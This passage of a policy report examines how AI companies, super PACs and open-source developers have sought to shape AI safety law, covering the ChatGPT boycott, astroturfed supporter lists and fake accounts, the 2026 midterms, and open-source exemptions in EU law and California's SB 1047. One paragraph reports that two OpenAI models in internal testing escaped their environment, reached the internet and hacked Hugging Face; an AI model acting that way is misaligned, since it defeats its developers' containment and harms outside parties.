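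The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. QuitGPT's organizers said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but that figure included people who had only shared a post or signed up on the website. Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added limits on surveillance to the contract.

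The boycott didn't do OpenAI lasting harm, since its products still have nearly 1 billion regular users. But it showed how easily people can switch assistants, and this time many moved to the company that had insisted on more safeguards. A developer that asked its users to fight a safety law would let a rival advertise itself as the responsible choice. Ride-hailing companies faced less of this risk, because Uber and Lyft wanted much the same laws.

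### Petitions for regulation

Supporters of AI rules have also run campaigns. The largest against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was a petition asking the Senate to remove it from the budget bill. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) reported more than 60,000 signatures on June 17, two weeks before the Senate voted to remove the moratorium. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, coordinated the petition with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and other nonprofits.

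The petition's 60,000 signatures were less than 1 percent of the number Google collected against SOPA in 2012, and senators had other reasons for their votes. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. A compromise also collapsed the night before the vote, when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support. The petition probably helped show that the issue had a public following, but those officials could have defeated the moratorium without it.

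The nonprofits used some of the same methods as companies. They wrote the petition, recruited the signers and publicized a favorable poll. In that poll, 81 percent of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." When the pollsters asked about the moratorium itself, 59 percent opposed it. That is a fairer measure of voters' views on it than the 81 percent figure, which made better publicity.

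In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much more demanding petition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed. Anyone in the world could sign, so a member of Congress can learn little from the total about voters at home. Still, the petition attracted more signatures than the defense of state laws did, even though its demand was far stricter than any American safety law.

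### What the 2026 midterms show about voters

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. Leading the Future, the super PAC network linked to the advocacy group Build American AI, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

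Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. But the company itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go toward elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the assemblymember behind the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Because both candidates wanted safety rules, the result provides almost no evidence about whether voters wanted them.

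The side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a declared winner on the morning after the November election, according to White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The groups had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns in these races and $28.3 million on winning ones.

Most of the money in these totals came from crypto. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, 86 percent of the money spent on the losing side. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White puts crypto's spending on the whole election at $170 million, about two-thirds of the two industries' combined total.

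AI groups also lost some races. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In Maine, the conservative AI group Alliance for a Better Future spent $810,000 supporting Senator Susan Collins, who also lost.

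The candidates' party affiliation explains these results at least as well as AI does. Democrats won all nine races that the industries lost, in a year when they took control of Congress, so a Republican backed by AI money may have lost because she was a Republican.

Support for regulation didn't protect Republicans either. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win his primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, who lost to a Democrat. Stan cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had backed them.

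Public First spent more than $63 million over the whole election cycle. Some of that seems to fall outside White's count of $79 million for all AI super PACs in House and Senate races, because Leading the Future spent at least $18 million on the New York primary and the general election alone, and the two sums together exceed $79 million. Either way, supporters of regulation had plenty of money, so the election didn't pit rich companies against unfunded citizens. With well-funded groups on both sides, it is also hard to say how people would have voted without the advertising.

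The AI industry spent little on the close races that would have tested its influence. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its autumn money into safe seats. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right, but the groups spent so little on close races that losing them would be weak evidence of that.

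Data centers got far more attention than safety laws. They use a lot of electricity and water, and voters blamed them for higher bills. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win important races. Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Those votes are the clearest evidence from the election because people were voting on the projects themselves, not on candidates with many other positions.

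Frequent AI users shared this hostility, even though they and developers both have an interest in getting data centers built. AI assistants run in data centers, and a shortage could make the service slower or more expensive. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 percent of adults in early spring to 61 percent in the summer. Among heavy users it was 60 percent, with 17 percent in favor.

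## What AI companies have done to organize supporters

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation, pays for election ads and in 2025 also launched a nonprofit called Build American AI. The nonprofit says it has signed up more than 500,000 supporters. It found them mainly through online ads, and no developer approached them through its product, so this is not an example of user mobilization. Some of the supporters may never have used a chatbot.

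### How Build American AI collected its names

Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported before the launch that the group would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. Its main message was that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI.

Build American AI does not have to name its donors. The super PAC Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to federal election data cited in Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The super PAC's money came largely from the AI business. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. By August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.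 Outsiders can't tell how much of that came from the super PAC and how much from anonymous donors.

Transformer used Google and Meta data to calculate that, by early March 2026, ads for the sign-up list had drawn 10 million to 12 million views and cost $500,000 to $600,000. That is about a dollar per name, and one name for every 20 to 24 views. Broadband companies paid about 50 cents for each fake net neutrality comment in 2017, but most of the people on this list seem to be real.

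The ads asked people to enter their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. One said that Congress "must act now," and another asked viewers to support President Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted stricter rules could easily have signed up after seeing either ad. Transformer found that the group had never explained what its national standard would contain, while its template letter to legislators proposed to "clear away unnecessary regulations." Since most Americans want more regulation of AI, the list probably includes people who disagree with the letters the group wants them to send.

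The group told Axios that it had built the list of "grassroots advocates" through online petitions and digital outreach. It said supporters were calling congressional offices, signing petitions and sending letters, but not donating. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, said that leading the world in AI appeals deeply to Americans as they learn more about it. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* gives no figures for the calls or letters. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware." He has an obvious reason to belittle it, but nobody can disprove his claim without those figures.

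Even a list of lukewarm supporters could be useful. When Stand With Crypto asked its members to write to the Senate in 2024, fewer than 3 percent did. At that rate, 500,000 people would send about 14,000 messages, or roughly 30 per House district. Congressional staff in the 2016 survey paid noticeably more attention to 20 letters than to two, so 30 might be enough for staff to mention a bill to their member. The real rate is probably lower, because crypto owners had money at stake and most people who clicked on an ad about China didn't.

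Build American AI also has established allies. In January 2026 Leamer signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) along with Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and the heads of other groups, most of them conservative or free-market. In August the nonprofit launched a campaign for data centers, using advertising and "grassroots engagement" and starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It will have to persuade even the people who use AI most, because a majority of them oppose new data centers nearby.

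### Paid influencers and fake accounts

The group also paid for support less openly. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video on behalf of Build American AI. The videos were supposed to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The agencies had offered Lorenz money to take part, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI.

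A later investigation suggests that the practice was common across the industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles. Its reporter identified them through tracking links used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays for clicks and sign-ups. Only one post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI. Some of the other campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke," which Build American AI would be unlikely to fund because it is tied to OpenAI's president, so Urban Legend probably had several clients.

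In April, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called *The Wire by Acutus*. Searches found no reporter of that name at the site, which ran articles attacking critics of the AI industry. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that AI had generated the site and linked it to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm involved in Leading the Future's work. Leading the Future said that an outside contractor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had dropped the contractor.

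Lorenz and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then exposed several anonymous accounts on X. One mocked people who fear AI. Another posed as someone who does and posted a picture of an assault rifle, which made the industry's critics look violent. Build American AI admitted in June that one of its vendors was behind the accounts, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

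The accounts clearly count as astroturfing, because a sponsor's contractor used them to pose as invented citizens. The supporter list is harder to classify. Its members are mostly real and gave their details to a named group, but they did so in response to an ad, so "grassroots" is a generous description. It is unclear whether anyone at Build American AI ordered the fake accounts.

### Whether OpenAI is behind the group

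Leamer told Transformer in a text message on May 3 that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them." He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say," but that they dealt with Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future. Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI.

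These statements may conflict less than they seem to. The Brockmans gave to the super PAC, which funded the nonprofit, and Leamer may have thought of their money as OpenAI's. No public record shows a payment from the company. But Leamer ran the nonprofit, so his belief that OpenAI had influence is stronger evidence than an outsider's suspicion.

Lawmakers may not distinguish between OpenAI and Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. That is one person's account, though an OpenAI researcher seemed to recognize the problem when he welcomed a company statement that employees could show to congressional staff. Transformer may have its own bias because its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules.

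### What Chris Lehane brought from Airbnb and crypto

Critics suspect OpenAI partly because of Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. He worked in Bill Clinton's White House, ran Airbnb's policy team when it organized hosts against Proposition F, and then helped set up Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. He also sits on Coinbase's board. In November 2023 he advised Sam Altman when OpenAI's board briefly removed him as chief executive. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that Lehane joined the company in early 2024 and was running its global policy by August.

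In a 2024 New Yorker profile, Lehane said that 15,000 active Airbnb hosts could affect who became mayor of a city. "The platforms are really the only ones who can speak to everyone now," he said, in a passage that Chief Organizer's *Tech as a Scary and Bully Political Force* (2024) reproduced. Charles Duhigg, who wrote the profile, added that reaching everyone doesn't guarantee success, because voters respond only to what they find persuasive. He still expected technology companies to use their users as "a lure and a weapon," according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024).

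Of the methods Lehane used before moving to AI, the super PAC has carried over most clearly. Fairshake threatened politicians' chances of reelection rather than trying to explain crypto to voters, and its ads were usually about other subjects. Leading the Future copied this approach, and Vlasto had been Fairshake's spokesman. Leading the Future announced its campaign against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, more than a year before the midterms. Bores thinks the early announcement was meant to frighten other lawmakers. Lehane advised the network when it was starting, but he says he is no longer involved and is displeased with some of its activities.

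Build American AI's list follows the example of Stand With Crypto, the Coinbase-backed group that graded politicians. Transformer argues that crypto's list helped mainly with appearances, because the industry could point to ordinary people instead of a few rich donors. This would be even more useful to AI companies, whose executives are unpopular with voters in both parties. But crypto owners had an investment in common, while the more than a billion people worldwide who now use AI have little in common politically.

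Lehane also turned to ballot measures, which he knew from Airbnb. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a California measure on AI and child safety. OpenAI then introduced a weaker competing measure, a decision the company says Lehane led. Common Sense Media called this a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo," but later joined OpenAI in a combined proposal. Other groups remained opposed. According to EPIC, they wrote in a letter that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and that a company with OpenAI's record "does not get to write the rules."

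Some critics also see Lehane's influence in OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that opposed its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI used one, which a sheriff's deputy delivered to Calvin's home, to request documents that included communications about SB 53, California's AI safety law. The subpoena is a matter of record, but critics only suspect that Lehane was involved, and OpenAI says its lawyers handle such requests.

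OpenAI, where Lehane now works, doesn't seem to have created an equivalent of Airbnb's host clubs. Few ChatGPT users have as much at stake as a host who would lose $15,000 a year under a new rule. The OpenAI Academy, which gives free training in AI, could be a starting point for organizing users. OpenAI says the Academy has more than 1 million members and has held nearly 100 events, including sessions for students, older adults and veterans. An Airbnb organizer would see the people at these events as sympathetic witnesses. So far, OpenAI describes the Academy only as a training program.

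### Whether a developer has asked its own users

A brief search found no case of OpenAI asking ChatGPT's users to oppose a safety bill. The search did not cover Anthropic, Google or Meta, or messages to developers who build on these companies' models, so there may have been campaigns that it missed. A notice to hundreds of millions of people would probably have made the news, but an email to a few thousand business customers might not have.

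OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists direct lobbying, partnerships with governments and unions, memberships in other organizations, and political action committees as subjects of its advocacy policy, but not appeals to users. That fits the search result, although a company planning such an appeal would have little reason to announce it in advance. Google, also an AI developer, has made such appeals. It used its home page to oppose SOPA and Brazil's disinformation bill, though neither was an AI safety law.

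Build American AI's ads are indirect evidence that OpenAI has not mobilized its users. The group would have had little need to pay a dollar per name if it could have put a notice in ChatGPT.

If OpenAI changed its mind about a bill in Illinois, it could put a notice above the box where people type their questions and show it only to accounts in the state. It knows the billing addresses of many subscribers, but it would probably have to ask free users for a zip code, as TikTok did. Anyone who tapped the notice could ask ChatGPT to write a letter, so no two letters would be the same. OpenAI could show this feature to every user without searching private conversations.

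A campaign aimed at business customers would be smaller but possibly more effective. OpenAI could email every firm in the state that pays to build on its models and warn that a law might delay the next model. Congressional staff give extra weight to letters from a large local company's employees, so a software firm with 300 employees in Peoria could help OpenAI more than thousands of casual ChatGPT users.

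OpenAI's own policy would limit a campaign to mobilize its users only slightly. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, June 1, 2026) says that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not use astroturfing. The company promises to make its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name." That would rule out a fake citizens' committee but allow a notice with OpenAI's name on it. The company also says it has made no donations to super PACs or candidates and will be open about it if that changes, but it makes no promise about user campaigns.

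American law wouldn't stop an open appeal either, although Washington State might require the company to report a large campaign there. European data protection law could be a greater obstacle.

The risk of losing users is a more immediate deterrent. The Irish Examiner opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* urged readers to cancel, partly because of the super PAC's fight against state AI laws. OpenAI was already taking some of the blame for a campaign it said it neither funded nor directed. It would find it harder to distance itself from a message inside its own app.

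### Why OpenAI now asks for rules

OpenAI may also no longer want the kind of law such a campaign would support. In 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license companies that develop large language models, but he later backed away from the idea. The company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. It then worked to shape SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and both laws largely reflect its preferences, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*.

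Lehane told Politico that he had particular success with governors, who worried that overly strict laws could cost their states some of the money from AI. A spokesperson for Gavin Newsom, California's governor, denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. If Lehane's account is right, OpenAI got milder laws through direct lobbying and did not need to involve its users.

He calls the next step "reverse federalism." Large states would pass similar laws, creating a national standard in practice that Congress could later adopt. The plan follows the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists got nearly identical laws through one state legislature after another. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, mostly because they didn't let people sue.

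In spring 2026, OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After its employees complained, the company dropped that bill and endorsed SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a version without the audits. He said he was pleasantly surprised and that the decision looked to him like a deliberate reset.

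Build American AI endorsed SB 315 too, after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite having spent millions of dollars opposing the bill's sponsor. People who gave Build American AI their names to oppose "state-by-state AI rules" were then on the list of a group that supported one of those rules. The organization's leaders could change its position without asking these people, which makes it hard to call them a grassroots movement.

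In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, although SB 53 did not require it to. On August 21 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to request changes to the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its request defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

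OpenAI went further on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted Congress to pass them before it adjourned and to apply them only to the few companies building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills on safety assessments, AI auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. He wrote that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills but had reconsidered because of recent jumps in AI's abilities.

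### What critics say about the change

Calvin says that OpenAI worked consistently to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047, then got New York's governor to weaken the RAISE Act. Lehane writes in his September essay that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both descriptions can be true if the company fought for weaker versions and accepted the results, but "supported" would then omit the most important part, the effort to weaken the bills. When Lehane wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had worked to improve SB 53, Calvin replied that he had laughed out loud.

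Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind. OpenAI can afford auditors and monitoring teams more easily than a smaller competitor, but its proposal exempts companies far from the frontier, so it isn't simply a way of burdening startups. OpenAI's endorsement of audits in Illinois is also good evidence that its position really changed, because it could have asked for another copy of California's law and probably had a fair chance of getting it.

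Federal preemption of state AI laws remains the most likely subject of a future fight. *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, by The Tech Oversight Project, reports that Altman met the House speaker, Mike Johnson, in June about the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which would have overridden many state laws. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, described the draft as a federal ceiling in place of a state floor. OpenAI could publicly support strict federal rules while bargaining over how many state rules they would replace. It could also ask its users to support the federal rules without mentioning the state laws they would override.

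### Where Anthropic, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz stand

Anthropic has less reason than its rivals to mobilize users against safety laws. It opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. That July it proposed a federal transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, and would protect whistleblowers. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, though it said it would prefer a federal law.

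Critics on both sides of the debate over AI rules have attacked Anthropic. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to get rules that would favor it over competitors. The Tech Oversight Project listed Anthropic among the large companies it said would gain from the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Transformer pointed out that Public First Action presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech," though its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Supporters of regulation can have a corporate sponsor too, and a campaign among Claude's users for a stricter law would raise the same questions about whose views it represented.

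Meta is more openly hostile to regulation. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, saying the code went beyond the AI Act. Politico reported that super PACs backed by Meta and Google spent a combined $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. Of the large developers, Meta probably comes closest to having both a reason to fight regulation and a way to reach nearly everyone, through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Yet it apparently sent European users no notices about the Digital Services Act, which affected those services much more directly than an AI safety law would.

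The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent of state AI laws. It has long warned against a "patchwork" of them, and the American Innovators Network, which it backs, opposed SB 315 and the RAISE Act. But the firm has no chatbot, so it can't send a notice to a billion people. It would have to work through the startups it funds or keep paying for ads. Leading the Future depends on donors who want different things, because OpenAI now supports state laws that the venture capitalists oppose.

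### Employees who want regulation

AI companies' own employees are another obstacle to a campaign against safety rules. In July 2026 a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They are a small minority of these companies' employees, but they know the technology, and lawmakers would find it hard to dismiss them as people who only responded to an ad.

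OpenAI's staff have already influenced the company's politics. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, and the June 1 statement followed shortly afterward. Obsolete argues that the statement's real purpose was to stop employees from feeling responsible for the super PAC. Even on that reading, the company took their objections seriously, probably because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. Employees would also have to build and send any campaign notice in ChatGPT, so the campaign's opponents might hear about it before users did.

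## How much power open-source developers have over AI safety law

Open-source developers publish code or AI models that other people may use, change and pass on. They are far fewer than ChatGPT's users and live all over the world, so a petition from them represents few votes in any one district. But they can read a bill closely. A typical chatbot user is unlikely to know what an audit requirement does, while a volunteer who maintains a code library can point to the definition that would make her liable for a stranger's product and suggest better wording.

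Some of these developers don't work for any company, which makes them more believable than a firm defending its own business. Others work for Microsoft, Meta or Google, and many volunteers rely on websites and foundations that large companies own or fund.

Open-source developers have won changes to several laws this way. They did best when an exemption had few drawbacks for anyone else. That is seldom true of exemptions from AI safety rules, because one of the supporters' concerns is the open release of powerful models.

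### The copyright exemption for code-sharing sites

The 2016 European copyright proposal was aimed at sites like YouTube, but its Article 13 also threatened GitHub, where programmers store and share code. In 2017 the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) and OpenForum Europe, an open-technology think tank, started the Save Code Share campaign. FSFE's *EU Copyright Review* (2017) warned that sites would have to install filters that could take down entire code repositories. When the campaign's website opened, OpenForum Europe reported that GitHub, the software project KDE and about 4,000 other companies, organizations and individuals had signed its open letter.

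GitHub also mobilized its users. GitHub's *EU wants to require platforms to filter uploaded content (including code)* (2018) showed programmers a mock error message in which a copyright filter rejected their work. According to CREATe's *GitHub call for Article 13 amendments* (2018), the company urged them to petition policymakers to exclude software repositories from the filtering duties. The appeal resembled Uber's fake "no cars" screen in New York, except that GitHub asked to change one definition rather than defeat the whole law.

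The definition took a year to settle. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, exempted only nonprofit repositories, so it would not have helped GitHub, which is a business. GitHub's *EU policymakers respond to developers on upload filters* (2018) pointed out that most open-source development happens on commercial platforms. It also quoted a technology trade association saying it knew of nobody who wanted code repositories to pay copyright owners more.

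Before the European Parliament voted on the EU copyright proposal in September 2018, its legal affairs committee and two party groups had each proposed excluding "open source software developing platforms" (GitHub, *How developers can defend open source from the EU copyright proposal*, 2018). Parliament adopted that wording. GitHub had wanted to exclude software archives and repositories more broadly (*What’s next for the EU copyright proposal?*, 2018). In October, GitHub's *EU copyright update* (2018) asked developers to contact Council members, who still favored limiting the exclusion to nonprofits. By December, OpenForum Europe and 30 other organizations had welcomed a "workable exclusion" (Nummelin Carlberg, *Open Letter*, 2018).

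The directive's final text exempts "open source software-developing and-sharing platforms," whether or not they are nonprofits. The developers got most of what they asked for, but GitHub warned in *The EU Copyright Directive* (2019) that the exclusion does not cover some software development.

About five million people signed the petition against Article 13 but failed to get it removed. Save Code Share, which began with less than a thousandth as many signatures, got the exemption it wanted. Its supporters were asking for much less, and record companies lost nothing if programmers could share code without a filter.

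The campaign for the exemption was already well under way when Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub in June 2018. At least one free-software supporter suspected that Microsoft's lobbyists had secured the exemption, and they may have helped with the final negotiations.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to make software and connected devices secure and to fix vulnerabilities after the sale. The proposal exempted open-source software supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity." But it treated charging for technical support as a sign of commercial activity, so a small project that sold a few support contracts might have had the same duties as a phone manufacturer.

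In April 2023 about a dozen foundations and associations, including the Eclipse Foundation, Linux Foundation Europe and the Open Source Initiative, wrote to EU lawmakers. They complained that nobody had properly consulted them and warned that the law would discourage open-source work. The Python Software Foundation, which looks after the programming language, asked for wording that would exempt public software repositories.

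The final regulation, adopted in October 2024, addresses these complaints fairly directly. Under its recitals, supplying open-source software "not monetised by their manufacturers" is not a commercial activity, and merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't amount to selling it. The regulation also creates a category called "open-source software steward" for organizations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes the rules for stewards as lighter and tailored to their role. Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report some security problems, but authorities can't fine them.

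This was a bigger achievement than the copyright exemption because the foundations persuaded lawmakers to create a legal category for them. It still did little to weaken the law's purpose, because a company that builds a commercial router from free code remains responsible for the router's security, and consumers can hold it to account.

### The EU AI Act and its limit

Developers made similar requests about the EU AI Act, but with less success. In July 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION published a joint paper asking lawmakers to confirm that sharing AI components in a public repository would not subject a developer to the Act. They also asked for a research exemption that would permit limited testing in real-world conditions. For foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, they wanted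 "proportional requirements", with separate treatment for open-source development.

The Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Its research exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, so the developers lost on that point.

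For general-purpose models, the developers got part of what they wanted. A provider that publishes its model's weights under a free license doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation required of closed providers, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies its safety and security commitments to every provider of such a model, open or closed. Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B with roughly 3.8 × 10^25 computing operations, nearly four times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

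The Commission's 2025 guidelines gave more protection to developers who modify someone else's model. They generally become providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Hardly any volunteers could afford that much computing power for a frontier model.

Concern for domestic companies also led governments to resist regulation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris startup known for its open-weight models. Less than three months after negotiators reached a deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its most capable model without open weights. This shows that a company can become less open after lawmakers have accommodated it, though it doesn't prove that Mistral's arguments for openness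 were insincere.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Such measures would come too late for copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### What California's SB 1047 required

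Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to expensive frontier models and was meant to prevent "critical harms," such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Under the version that the legislature passed, a developer had to do the following before it began training a covered model:

- protect the model against theft and unauthorized changes
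- build in the ability to shut it down completely
- write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially help someone cause a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent that. From 2026 it would have needed a yearly independent audit. It would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not have retaliated against whistleblowers. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training, rising to 30 percent for later violations.

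Two of these duties were especially awkward for open-weight developers. The first was to be able to shut a model down, which a company can do on its own servers but not on other people's computers. The second was to consider what other people might do to the model after downloading it.

Suppose Meta spends $200 million training a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, then publishes the weights. Someone spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning away the refusals and uses the model to attack a power grid. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could argue that Meta should have expected this and not released the model in that form. Opponents compared this to blaming an engine manufacturer for a getaway car. Supporters replied that a company should not give a model to everyone if it could not stop the model from helping to kill large numbers of people.

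The bill would not have covered students or volunteers who made small changes to a model. But they depended on models that Meta and a few other companies gave away, so they feared those companies would stop.

### What the developers won from Wiener

Wiener changed the bill several times:

| Subject | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or enough for similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training costs |
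| Shutdown | Wording that critics thought covered other people's copies | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models | No clear point at which responsibility moved to the person making the changes | Moves after at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |
| Safety promises | Certified under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Enforcement before any harm | Broad powers | Mainly for imminent threats |

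The shutdown and fine-tuning changes addressed complaints that only people familiar with open models were likely to make. When Wiener announced the last major amendments in August, he said his earlier changes had accommodated the needs of the open-source community. Anthropic, which had sent him a detailed list of requests, had more influence on the August amendments than that community did.

The fine-tuning threshold protected open-weight developers less than it seemed to. It shielded people who spent less than $10 million modifying a model, but the original developer remained responsible for the modified models. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the threshold would not have protected Meta in the power-grid example.

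### Who campaigned against the bill

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led much of the opposition. It had invested in Mistral, gave grants to open-source AI developers and hired a lobbyist with close ties to Governor Gavin Newsom. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter that about 140 founders signed. The perjury clause applied only to knowingly false statements, but some opponents claimed that developers could go to prison if they failed to predict how someone would misuse a model. Wiener accused both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator of spreading inaccurate claims.

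Prominent academics also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded a startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, argued that developers would hesitate to build on a model if its maker might have to switch it off. Other opponents included Andrew Ng, a group of University of California researchers, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent legislators a joint letter of concern. The AI Alliance, a group founded by Meta and IBM to promote open AI, also opposed the bill.

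Some people with a record in open technology supported SB 1047, including Lawrence Lessig, who co-founded Creative Commons and had served on the board of the Free Software Foundation; Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the open-source blockchain Ethereum; and Yoshua Bengio, whose laboratory had produced Theano, an early open-source library for machine learning. Nobody seems to have polled ordinary open-source developers, so the opponents' claim to speak for the community is hard to check.

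### Why Newsom vetoed it

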